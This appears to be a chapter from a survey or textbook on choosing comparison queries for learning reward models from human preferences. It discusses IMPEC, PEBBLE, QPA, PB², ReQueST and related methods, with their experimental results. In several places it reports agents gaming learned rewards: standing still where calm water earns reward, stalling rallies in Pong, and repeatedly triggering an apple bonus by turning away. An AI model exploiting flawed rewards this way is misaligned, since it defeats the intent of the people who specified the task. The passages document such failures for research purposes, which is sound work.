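*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests whether better selection helps when misleading patterns are built into the recordings. It uses six tasks in a small grid world. In three of them, the agent must carry a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In a run that goes straight to the goal and stays there, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. An agent trained on that reward can earn it by standing still anywhere.

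Each of the other three tasks had a pattern that held 90 per cent of the time in training and disappeared in testing. The goal was usually in the same square, the right door was usually in the upper wall, or the key the agent had to fetch was usually yellow.

Chen and colleagues recorded an agent at three stages of training, from almost random to fully trained. They limited low-scoring runs to 10 per cent of the recordings because real operators avoid costly failures. In the water tasks, the most useful evidence comes from runs in which the agent stops away from the goal. These runs score low, so the cap makes them scarce.

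Their remedy, IMPEC, ranks whole runs instead of asking about separate pairs:

1. Train a reward model on random pairs, keeping a probability distribution over its parameters.
2. Find the run whose place in the ranking would give the highest information gain.
3. Ask the rater to compare it with runs already in the ranking until its place is clear. The reward model's prediction suggests where to start.
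4. Infer how the new run compares with every other run in the ranking, and add these comparisons to the training data.

A full ranking of 30 runs, the largest allowed, yields up to 435 comparisons. The table shows the trained agents' average true reward over five runs. Each method was limited to 300 questions on the easier tasks and 600 on the harder ones.

| Task | Random pairs | IMPEC | Information gain | Volume removal |
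|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Lava, usual goal square | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC clearly outperformed random pairs in the first four tasks, although the p-values for the three water tasks were between 0.08 and 0.10. Choosing separate pairs by information gain was not reliably better than choosing them at random. In a further test with 25 runs per method, 2 agents failed with IMPEC, compared with 6 each for random pairs and information gain. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

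With 900 random pairs, some agents still failed, but with 1,500 the results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times the data, because IMPEC started from 150 random pairs. But the rater also had to answer 150 questions to build IMPEC's ranking, so IMPEC reduced the rater's time by a factor of five.

Random pairs could catch up, which suggests that the recordings contained enough exceptions to the misleading pattern. If the water had been calm only at the goal, no way of choosing pairs could have separated the two explanations.

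IMPEC may do worse with real people. A single wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place, and the method then infers further wrong comparisons from it. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their simulated answers low and list this as a limitation.

### Signs that a pool is exhausted

One sign that the pool lacks informative comparisons is that the highest selection score is close to zero while the belief is still wide. In the earlier town, every detour trades asphalt for an equal length of grass. Suppose that after many answers the robot's belief is centred on (−1, −2, −5), with a standard deviation of 2 in the direction where both penalties rise together and 0.05 in the directions the pool can reveal. The best pair in the pool has an information gain of only 0.005 bits, while the pair with repaved asphalt, which is not in the pool, would offer about 0.5 bits. If the belief were narrow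 in every direction, a low top score would mean that the robot had learned the weights.

Reward models in an ensemble hardly disagree when they share a mistake, such as rewarding calm water, so their disagreement may not reveal it. The mistake shows up only when a rater watches what an agent trained on the reward does.

Another sign, also seen in Tien and colleagues' experiments, is a reward model that predicts well within the pool while the agent trained on it behaves badly. In the traffic task, Shin and colleagues found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement produced a reward model that correctly predicted 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, compared with 84 per cent for random pairs, but the agent trained on it did worse than the one trained with random pairs.

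Scores that stop improving are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that queries beyond the first 100 added almost nothing, but the agents levelled off at 84 on a pushing task and at only 38 on a disassembly task. In a simulation, researchers can look for the cause by training another agent on the same recordings with the true reward. If that agent does much better, the learned reward is the problem. If it does equally badly, the recordings or the training algorithm are limiting the agent, and more queries will not help.

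Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best one. Choosing queries only from recordings adds a term to this bound. The term is larger when the situations that the best behaviour passes through are rare in the recordings, and it shrinks with more recordings but not with more queries.

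## Selecting comparisons from a learning agent's replay buffer

A reinforcement learner keeps adding new trajectories to its replay buffer as it trains, so a candidate pool drawn from the buffer changes during training. The pool starts with the aimless movements of an untrained agent and gradually fills with behaviour the agent has learned from the reward model. If the reward model mistakenly encourages some behaviour, that behaviour soon appears in the pool, where a rater can mark it down. A reward model trained on a fixed set of recordings can only learn about the behaviour in those recordings.

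### Asking questions while the agent trains

Christiano and colleagues built the system that most later work starts from. It draws ten random candidate pairs for every pair it shows a rater, and chooses the ones on which three reward models disagree most. Each model is trained on a different random resample of the raters' answers so far.

The raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the true reward because raters gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past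 the first level.

The system questioned raters more often early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the questions were about the untrained agent's behaviour. The rate of questions then fell steadily and had halved by two million steps. The early questions give the agent a usable reward to start from, and the later ones cover behaviour that did not exist at the beginning.

Christiano and colleagues then used a simulated rater to test the design with parts removed one at a time. On some tasks, choosing pairs by ensemble variance gave worse results than choosing them at random. They called the variance method a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question.

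Asking every question at the start of training was much more harmful. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent then moved into situations that those clips did not cover.

The timing of answers may also explain why human raters did slightly worse than simulated ones on most of the games. The contractors worked at uneven rates, and a burst of labelling produces many answers about whatever the agent is doing at that moment.

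### Exploring before the first question

Early in training, the replay buffer holds little worth comparing. An untrained robot with many joints mostly twitches or falls over, so any two clips look much alike and the rater can't use them to show what the robot should do. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes two remedies. One is to start with demonstrations of the task, which can be expensive to collect. The other needs no human input and comes from PEBBLE, a method that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published earlier the same year.

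PEBBLE lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its kth nearest neighbour)

The neighbours come from the states the agent has visited so far. If the delivery robot kept circling one block, each state it reached would be very close to its nearest neighbours and the reward would be low, so the robot would learn to try other streets. In the B-Pref experiments, the agent explored this way for 10,000 steps before the first query.

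PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so that the agent doesn't learn from a mix of outdated and current rewards. This lets the agent reuse old experience, so it needs far fewer steps in the environment than the 2017 system, which learned only from fresh trajectories.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested exploratory pre-training on a simulated two-legged runner that had to satisfy two raters with conflicting preferences. Agents that skipped the exploration phase learned faster at first but ended up with lower returns. However, the exploration reward ignores what people want, so a robot with many joints can earn it for new but useless poses, such as different positions lying on the floor.

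### Six simulated raters and four ways of choosing

Before B-Pref, researchers usually tested these methods with a simulated rater that never made mistakes. B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, instead used six simulated raters, each with at most one human weakness, to show the effect of each weakness separately.

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
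| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the answer |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good when their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The standards for "poor" and "close" have to change as the agent improves, so the Skip and Equal raters use a threshold of one tenth of the average reward that the current agent earns in a clip of the same length. If the agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, it earns about 25 points in a 50-step clip, and the Equal rater treats any difference below 2.5 points as a tie.

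Wrong answers did the most harm. PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic ones. On the harder task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the Equal and Skip raters were more useful than the Oracle, apparently because the Oracle has to choose even between nearly identical clips, which teaches the reward model distinctions that don't matter.

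Lee and colleagues used the walking task to compare four ways of selecting queries from PEBBLE's stored experience, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers and ten runs each. Three were random selection, ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy. The fourth, coverage, does not use the reward model and picks pairs that are spread out, so that every candidate is close to a chosen pair.

Selecting comparisons by disagreement or by entropy led to higher returns than selecting them at random. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Adding coverage to disagreement or entropy did not improve on using either one alone.

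The Equal rater judged more of the disagreement and entropy queries to be ties, yet the agents trained on those answers still earned more reward. This fits the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, in which "About Equal" answers were themselves informative. The advantage may therefore depend on an interface that lets raters declare a tie, and the comparison covers only one task.

Lee and colleagues also tried asking more questions early in training, or more questions late in training. Neither schedule worked much better than asking the same number each time.

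### When the questions concern places the agent never goes

These gains from selection were modest, given that some answers can be much more informative than others. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward models tend to disagree most about unfamiliar behaviour, and much of the unfamiliar behaviour in a replay buffer comes from earlier versions of the agent. An answer about it may improve the reward model overall without helping the current agent choose its actions. They call this mismatch between the queries and the agent's current policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) query-policy misalignment.

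In their first demonstration, a point has to cross a square to a goal in the far corner, and eight questions are answered in total. Random selection and ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from parts of the square that the current agent did not visit. The agent learned faster when the questions came from its latest trajectories. The reward it learned penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which measured distance to the goal.

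Hu and colleagues' remedy was simple: they kept only the latest 10 trajectories on most tasks and picked pairs from them at random, using a single reward model. PEBBLE's settings in these tests kept 100 trajectories, and random selection from that pool would take both clips from the latest 10 only about 1 per cent of the time.

To check the diagnosis, they measured how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in the clips shown to the rater. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE with disagreement selection. Changing only the source of the queries raised the likelihood and improved performance on all three tasks they tried.

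The full method, QPA, also draws half of the agent's training experience from the same recent trajectories. It applies each answer about a pair of 50-step clips to 20 pairs of shorter snippets cut from those clips, in addition to the original pair. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, using a simulated rater that makes no mistakes. The figures are average returns over five runs with standard deviations, except in the last two rows, which give success rates.

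| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
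| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

The gain is large for a two-legged robot when few answers are available. On the drawer and door tasks, it is small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the gain must also come from the changes to training and the extra snippets, since changing the agent's training experience helped a little on its own in some tasks.

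Hu and colleagues then tested whether including some queries about older behaviour would help, in case the agent had forgotten something good. They drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the whole buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined. Old trajectories contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so most of the queries about them used up feedback that was needed on the current agent's behaviour.

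If the recent pool is very small, its clips may be too alike to compare because they come from the same few trajectories. But keeping 50 trajectories instead of 10 removed the benefit on the four-legged running task.

*LEMUR* shows that fresh queries aren't always necessary. Throughout training, Adikari and colleagues drew every query from the buffer that the agent had filled while exploring. On the running task, their agents earned over 90 per cent as much as agents trained on the true rewards. But by default each rater gave 3,900 answers, compared with 100 for Hu and colleagues' running agent. With that many answers, a reward model can learn enough even if some of them are about places the agent will never go.

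### What a reward model loses by following the agent

Hu and colleagues support their method with a bound on the error in the agent's estimate of its own future reward. Let ε be the average error of the reward model in the situations that the current policy visits, γ the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and α the error from the agent's own value learning. Then

average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

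With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the error in the total discounted reward. Reward errors in states the policy never visits do not appear in the formula, which is the argument for ignoring them.

However, the bound only covers how well the agent can judge its current behavior, and to improve, it must also judge alternatives. Suppose the paved detour is closed, and the delivery robot has to choose between route A across the park and route B along the road. The asphalt-averse user prefers A, scoring it −1.8 against −2.9 for B. The robot has learned the correct penalties for length and asphalt but puts the grass penalty at 5 instead of 2, so it scores A at −3.0 and B at −2.9 and takes the road.

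Soon all of the robot's recent trips follow the road. They don't differ in how much grass they cross, so no answer comparing them can correct the grass penalty, and the robot keeps to the road. The full replay buffer would still contain an early trip through the park. Comparing that trip with one along the road would reveal the mistake, since this user would pick the park three times out of four.

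Hu and colleagues answer that the learning algorithm should handle exploration. The algorithm they use rewards the agent for varying its actions, so new behaviour keeps entering the recent pool, and removing that reward made the agents perform worse. This would help the delivery robot only if it strayed all the way across the park, rather than taking a few random steps onto the grass.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) reports a navigation task in which QPA's way of selecting comparisons wasn't enough. Both the QPA agent and the PB² agent learned from the first four answers to favour the upper left of the map. After 20 answers, the QPA agent was still stuck there, while the PB² agent had found a route to the goal.

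PB² trains three agents with the same reward model and compares clips from different ones:

1. The first agent, called the anchor, simply tries to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A separate network learns to guess which agent visited a given state. The other two agents earn a bonus for states that give away who they are, so they learn to behave differently from the anchor and from each other.
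3. An agent gets this bonus only while it earns at least 90 per cent of the anchor's predicted reward. This keeps the agents from finding distinctive ways to fail.
4. After each round of answers, the other two agents restart from a copy of the anchor, and the bonus stops for a while so that they can adapt to the new reward.

The table shows average true returns over five runs on two navigation tasks. Higher is better, so −141 beats −285.

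| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PB² had the highest average for most numbers of answers, but not for 10 in the square or 8 in the maze. The standard deviations are mostly between 20 and 160 points, so few of the individual comparisons are reliable. Of the other two methods, PEBBLE did better than QPA on both tasks with the fewest answers, and QPA overtook it as the number grew. Questions about older and more varied behaviour may be most valuable while the reward model still has the general direction wrong.

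PB² should also produce pairs whose clips are easier to tell apart. Driss and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater that answers at random whenever two returns are within a set percentage of each other. When the rater made no mistakes, PB² and QPA performed about equally on the locomotion tasks. With a threshold of 10 per cent, PB² reached a return of about 750 on two-legged walking, compared with about 400 for QPA and about 350 for PEBBLE. This rater guesses where B-Pref's Equal rater would declare a tie, so the gap might be smaller if the rater could call the clips equal.

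One of their baselines also trained several agents, but gave each its own reward model from an ensemble instead of a bonus for being different. The reward models were so similar that the agents behaved alike, and the results were close to QPA's. If three reward models barely differ, their disagreement is also a poor guide to which questions to ask.

### Picking pairs by movement or by predicted reward

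*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs that a person could judge easily, and does not use the reward model to find them. The method draws random pairs of clips of a robot arm from the replay buffer and keeps the 30 per cent with the most movement, because a clip of an arm hovering in one place gives little information about the task. From these it picks the pairs whose clips differ most in the arm's direction of movement.

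As published, the second step uses principal component analysis to find each arm's main line of movement. The analysis assigns the forward direction along that line arbitrarily, so two arms moving the same way can score as if they were moving in opposite directions.

SENIOR also changes how the agent explores, by giving it a bonus for states that are common in the clips raters have compared but rare in its own experience. This directs exploration towards the task more than PEBBLE's search for novelty does. Ni and colleagues tested the combination on six tasks with doors, windows and handles, with 250 or 1,000 answers per task. The table gives average success rates over five runs. MRN is an existing method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the raters' answers.

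| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SENIOR added to MRN | 88% | 97% |
| SENIOR added to PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |

On the door-lock task, SENIOR with MRN needed 250 answers to succeed nearly every time, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. The selection method and the exploration bonus each helped on their own, and combining them worked best.

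Ni and colleagues argue that their pairs are easier for people to judge, but the rater in these tests was a program that always chose the higher reward, so easier pairs cannot have made its answers more accurate. The gain must have come from more informative pairs and better exploration, and any benefit from fewer human errors would be additional. The table is also evidence against a general rule that recent trajectories are best, since QPA and PEBBLE tied. QPA's success rate was 90 per cent on the door lock but only 26 per cent at closing a window.

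*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to searching the whole replay buffer, but with a different score. Like OPRIDE, it aims to avoid wasting questions on bad behaviour. It adds the predicted reward to the uncertainty, so a pair ranks highly when the clips might be good and their reward is uncertain. For the delivery robot, this would favour an old trip through the park over an old trip into a ditch. UBP2 also ranks candidates from the whole buffer together, whereas earlier systems scored a random batch and could miss the best pairs.

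The agent also uses uncertainty to decide what experience to collect. It simulates many sequences of actions with a learned model and picks the one with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty. The uncertainty covers the reward, the model's predictions and the estimate of later rewards. The agent takes the first action in the sequence, then plans again. Raters see only clips of what the agent actually did. Once the budget of rater answers runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

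On robot-arm tasks from the same benchmark, UBP2 succeeded earlier than planning without the uncertainty terms and, in most cases, earlier than methods without a simulator. Nabail and colleagues changed both the exploration and the choice of queries, so the advantage over other methods can't be credited to the choice of queries alone.

### How long a clip should be

Anyone who samples clips from a replay buffer also has to choose how long each clip should be. Under the Bradley-Terry model, longer clips make small but steady differences easier to see. If one gait earns 0.05 more per step than another, a rater who sees a single step of each will pick the better one 51 per cent of the time. Over 50 steps the gap grows to 2.5, and the rater picks the better one 92 per cent of the time. But the rater's choice applies to the whole clip, so the reward model has to be trained without a label showing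 which of the 50 steps led to that choice.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Using single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons to reach the same results on the robot tasks. Raters took a while to understand even very short clips, and beyond a certain length their rating time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun, since below it extra frames added almost no rating time. They used clips of about 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games, though they suspected that such short clips contributed to the problems in Q*bert.

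A short clip also leaves out how the agent got into its situation. The two clips in a pair usually start from different states, so one agent may have been luckier before the clip began. The contractors were told to ignore this and judge only what happened on screen. If the agent had already died when an Atari clip started, they were to treat the clip as average play.

Adikari and colleagues compared clip lengths on their running task, with 300 answers from each of two simulated raters. Agents trained on 1-step or 35-step clips learned faster at first but stopped improving by about 200,000 steps, while agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. In a separate test, choosing pairs by entropy from ten times as many candidates gave only a small gain over choosing them at random. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more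 than which clips the system picks.

That conclusion holds for a fixed number of answers, but a simulated rater spends no time watching clips, while a person needs more time to watch longer ones. When the researchers acted as raters, they each judged 200 pairs of 50-step clips in just under half an hour, or up to 9 seconds per answer, about twice as long as the contractors took in 2017. The test also covered a single task, and all the queries came from the exploration phase, so it doesn't show how clip length compares with choosing recent trajectories.

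Longer clips help less if raters mostly remember the end. For B-Pref's Myopic rater, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry more than half the weight. Lengthening a clip from 25 steps to 50 doubles the viewing time but increases the total weight of its steps by only 7 per cent.

QPA uses snippets to get more training data from each pair of long clips without asking raters again. This assumes that if one 50-step clip is better than another, then a stretch of 35 to 45 steps from the first is also better than a stretch from the second. The assumption is reasonable for running, where every second looks much like the last, but less safe for a task like opening a door, where a clip may be better only because of its final steps. Hu and colleagues tested up to 100 snippets per answer and found that the extra data usually helped, but that more was not always better.

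## Synthesising trajectories that no agent has executed

A replay buffer holds only what the agent has already done. If the delivery robot has never driven near the canal, the buffer has no clip of it rolling towards the water, so no selection score can choose one to show a rater. Driving the robot there to record one would risk the accident the designers want to prevent. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed synthesising the clip instead. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), uses a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens after each action.

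### How ReQueST makes a query

1. Collect trajectories without asking anyone about them, and train the simulator on them. It learns where runs start and which state follows each state and action. If the states are images, an encoder compresses each one to a short list of numbers (32 in a driving game), and a decoder turns the predictions back into pictures.
2. Train a first set of reward models on a few labelled demonstrations, which may be clumsy.
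3. Synthesise a trajectory for each of the four aims in the table below. The simulator and the reward models are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change to any part of the trajectory would affect its score, and improve it little by little.
4. Ask the rater to label every step as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Retrain the reward models on all the labels and return to step 3, until the rater is satisfied with what the clips show.
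6. Deploy an agent that simulates possible actions and takes those with the highest predicted reward.

| Aim | Score J(τ) of a trajectory τ | Reason for asking | Clip from the driving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How much the reward models disagree about each step | The label is likely to change the reward models | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Sum of the predicted rewards | The behaviour may be bad and the reward models wrong | The car follows the road round a bend |
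| Low predicted reward | Minus the sum of the predicted rewards | Dangerous behaviour is rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Distance from the trajectories already labelled | Early estimates of uncertainty are unreliable | The car stands still |

Maximising predicted reward can expose mistakes that all the reward models in an ensemble share, which selecting for disagreement between them would miss. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the clip with the highest predicted reward would probably show the spoon going past the mouth, and a rater would spot the problem before any robot tried the motion.

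### Balancing information against realism

An optimiser that cared only about J could produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the map. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism and looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the simulator. It is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each next state, given the state and action before it. It leaves out the probability of the actions. Driving into the canal therefore doesn't lower p(τ), however rarely anyone does it, but floating across the canal lowers it a lot.

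λ sets the weight given to realism. Suppose J is the information gain from a pair of routes, and the delivery robot is trying to learn which of the two users from earlier it has, the one averse to asphalt or the one averse to grass. A realistic pair compares 1 km of grass with 1 km of asphalt and yields 0.72 bits. In another pair, the robot passes through a wall to reach a larger lawn, so the pair compares 2 km of each and yields 0.98 bits. If the second pair is a million times less likely under the simulator, its log p is lower by 13.8. The robot should show the realistic pair when 13.8λ exceeds the roughly 0.25 bits it gives up, so when λ is above about 0.018.

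With λ = 0, the optimiser may choose any sequence of states. Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ to mean that the optimiser chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the simulator computes the rest of the trajectory.

### From labels to comparisons

ReQueST collects labels on single steps, but Reddy and colleagues note that raters could compare the synthetic trajectories instead. The uncertainty score carries over almost unchanged. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between each reward model's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction. That average equals the information gain, with the ensemble standing in for the belief. In ReQueST the predictions concern a step's label. For a comparison they concern the rater's choice, and the optimiser has to search for both trajectories at once:

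maximise information gain(A, B) + λ[log p(A) + log p(B)]

Finding wrongly high rewards is harder, because a comparison does not show whether either trajectory is good in absolute terms. One solution is to pair the trajectory that the reward model scores highest with a recorded run that people already like. If the rater prefers the recording, the predicted reward was too high.

Sadigh and colleagues synthesised pairs of trajectories in 2017 using known equations of motion. Pace and colleagues instead use a simulator trained on recordings. Their method, Sim-OPRL, shows raters behaviour that could still be the best, because finding a good policy takes fewer answers than learning the whole reward function. When it then trains the agent, it subtracts two penalties from the predicted reward, one for uncertainty about the reward and one for uncertainty about the simulator. In their experiments,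 synthesising pairs this way worked better than choosing them from the recordings.

Part of the possible error depends on the recordings and not on the number of answers, as in the bound by Yang and colleagues. Here this is because an agent planning in a flawed simulator can fall short of the best behaviour even if it knows the true reward.

### Tests with simulated raters

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using programs as raters. In the navigation task, a point moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training, the point started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right and had to go round the trap to reach the goal.

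Two comparison methods took their queries from ordinary rollouts, which are trajectories an agent produces by acting in the training environment. One agent acted at random and the other pursued the reward learned so far. Neither agent encountered the trap, so their reward models recognised no unsafe states. In the test, the resulting agents fell into the trap 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

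The synthetic clips also corrected a different error. The demonstrations ran from the lower left up to the goal, so the reward model assigned even higher reward to going further up and to the right. The first high-reward queries therefore ended up in the far corner, and the rater labelled them neutral.

This result is weak evidence about learned simulators. Reddy and colleagues wrote the equation of motion by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere in the square. With λ = 0, the rater was in effect labelling points on a map of the square. The researchers also placed the starting points so that ordinary rollouts would miss the trap, and they describe the λ = 0 condition as a sanity check. When they tested the agents from the starting point used in training instead, ReQueST did no better than ordinary rollouts, and sometimes did worse.

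A task with handwritten digits had a similar design. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the image generator was trained on all ten. ReQueST's queries could therefore include digits that were absent from the comparison method's training data.

The driving game, Car Racing, is better evidence because training and test conditions were the same and the simulator was learned from images. ReQueST still beat ordinary rollouts, which seldom left the road and so gave the reward model few examples of grass. It also did far better than showing random clips from the same simulator. Leaving out the search for low-reward trajectories hurt most on this task, while searching for trajectories the reward model was uncertain about mattered most in the other two.

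| Task | Training and test conditions | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Different digits | Intermediate |
| Navigation | Opposite corners | 0 (only 0 and ∞ tried) |
| Car Racing | The same | ∞ |

Reddy and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that strange queries are worthwhile if the agent will later face strange situations and wasteful otherwise. But a designer has to set λ before knowing how different the new conditions will be. Each result also averages only three runs, and a program that reads the true state can correctly label a bizarre clip that might baffle a person.

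### Human contractors in three-dimensional scenes

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated raters with people. The agent sees a small colour picture from its own point of view. It has to eat three apples by walking up to them, and one apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the task, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena.

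Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the scenes, with instructions to go everywhere but avoid the edge. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 trajectories for training the simulator, which could also be used for other tasks in the same scenes. Contractors then watched 50-frame clips generated by the simulator and drew reward sketches, which are curves drawn with the mouse to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. They spent eight hours sketching rewards for 500 clips of random actions, then two hours on 200 clips optimised for high or low predicted reward. The optimiser could change only the actions, which corresponds to λ = ∞.

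| Agent | Apples eaten (of 3) | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, counting those during training |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | At least 900 falls before it learned to avoid the edge |
| Random actions | 1 | Fell in about half of its runs |

All the falls during ReQueST's training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those runs and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. It learned to keep away from the edge without any recording of a fall, because contractors gave lower ratings to clips in which it came close.

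In another version, two red blocks stood in the arena, and the distance between them determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and barely ate any apples. ReQueST's agent took its reward from the sketches, so pushing the blocks did not increase its reward, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

The type of feedback mattered a great deal. With ReQueST's original labels instead of sketches, the agent ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. A sketch also gives credit for getting closer to an apple. Comparisons might do the same, since a rater can prefer the clip that ends nearer an apple, but the experiment did not test them. Nor did it test an agent trained only on random imagined clips, so we can't tell how much the optimised clips contributed.

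An agent rewarded for being near apples would stand beside one forever, so the researchers supplemented the sketches with a hand-written rule. The rule added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent learned to trigger the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

### Letting a person drive the simulator

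Optimising clips is slow, and the rater has to wait. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, found that ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate each 50-step segment on Car Racing. Their best ReQueST agent needed 75 segments, which took about four hours of computing on top of the labelling. They say MoP-RL, an existing version that asks raters to compare clips, has the same problem because it runs a search inside the simulator to make each clip.

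In their alternative, a person drives the car inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys, sometimes going off the road on purpose. Ten episodes took five minutes. The system then cuts the driving into segments and pairs them at random, so the driver's judgement replaces the selection score.

The agent trained on driven clips earned a higher average return than ReQueST when both used the same kind of labels, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.06, with ten test runs each). The driven clips were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 compared with 14.4 for the optimised clips.

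They also compared feedback types using driven clips. The rater took about 7 seconds to make a comparison and under 2 seconds to give a label, but from 20 minutes of feedback onwards, agents trained on comparisons did considerably better than agents trained on labels for the same amount of rater time. This is direct evidence that people can usefully compare clips from a learned simulator, although most of the answers came from one person who knew the task well.

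A driver can only show mistakes they think of, whereas ReQueST's high-reward clips reveal what the current reward model gets wrong. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest training on the driver's clips first, then running a few rounds of optimisation to find mistakes the driver missed.

### Trajectories written by a language model

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate examples of useful behaviour before the agent has learned any. The model writes a plan for the task, such as reaching for a door handle and then pulling, and turns each step into code. Running the code from different starting positions and with different settings, such as the height at which the arm approaches, produces varied trajectories. These go into the replay buffer before training starts, whereas PEBBLE's buffer would hold only the results of undirected exploration.

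PRIMT treats its generated trajectories as ordinary candidates for comparison and does not assume they are good. An earlier method, RL-SaLLM-F, had a language model rewrite poor trajectories and automatically counted each rewrite as better than the original. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RL-SaLLM-F performed poorly on tasks with many joints and objects, where the rewrites were often bad.

During training, PRIMT also makes pairs that differ in one place. After a clear preference, the language model picks a step that seems responsible for it and makes that step worse, for example by closing the gripper slightly late. It smooths two or three steps on either side and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward model then learns to give the two versions different rewards at the edited step and equal rewards elsewhere. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be two routes that are identical except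 at one crossing, so the feature difference ψ would contain only the effect of that crossing.

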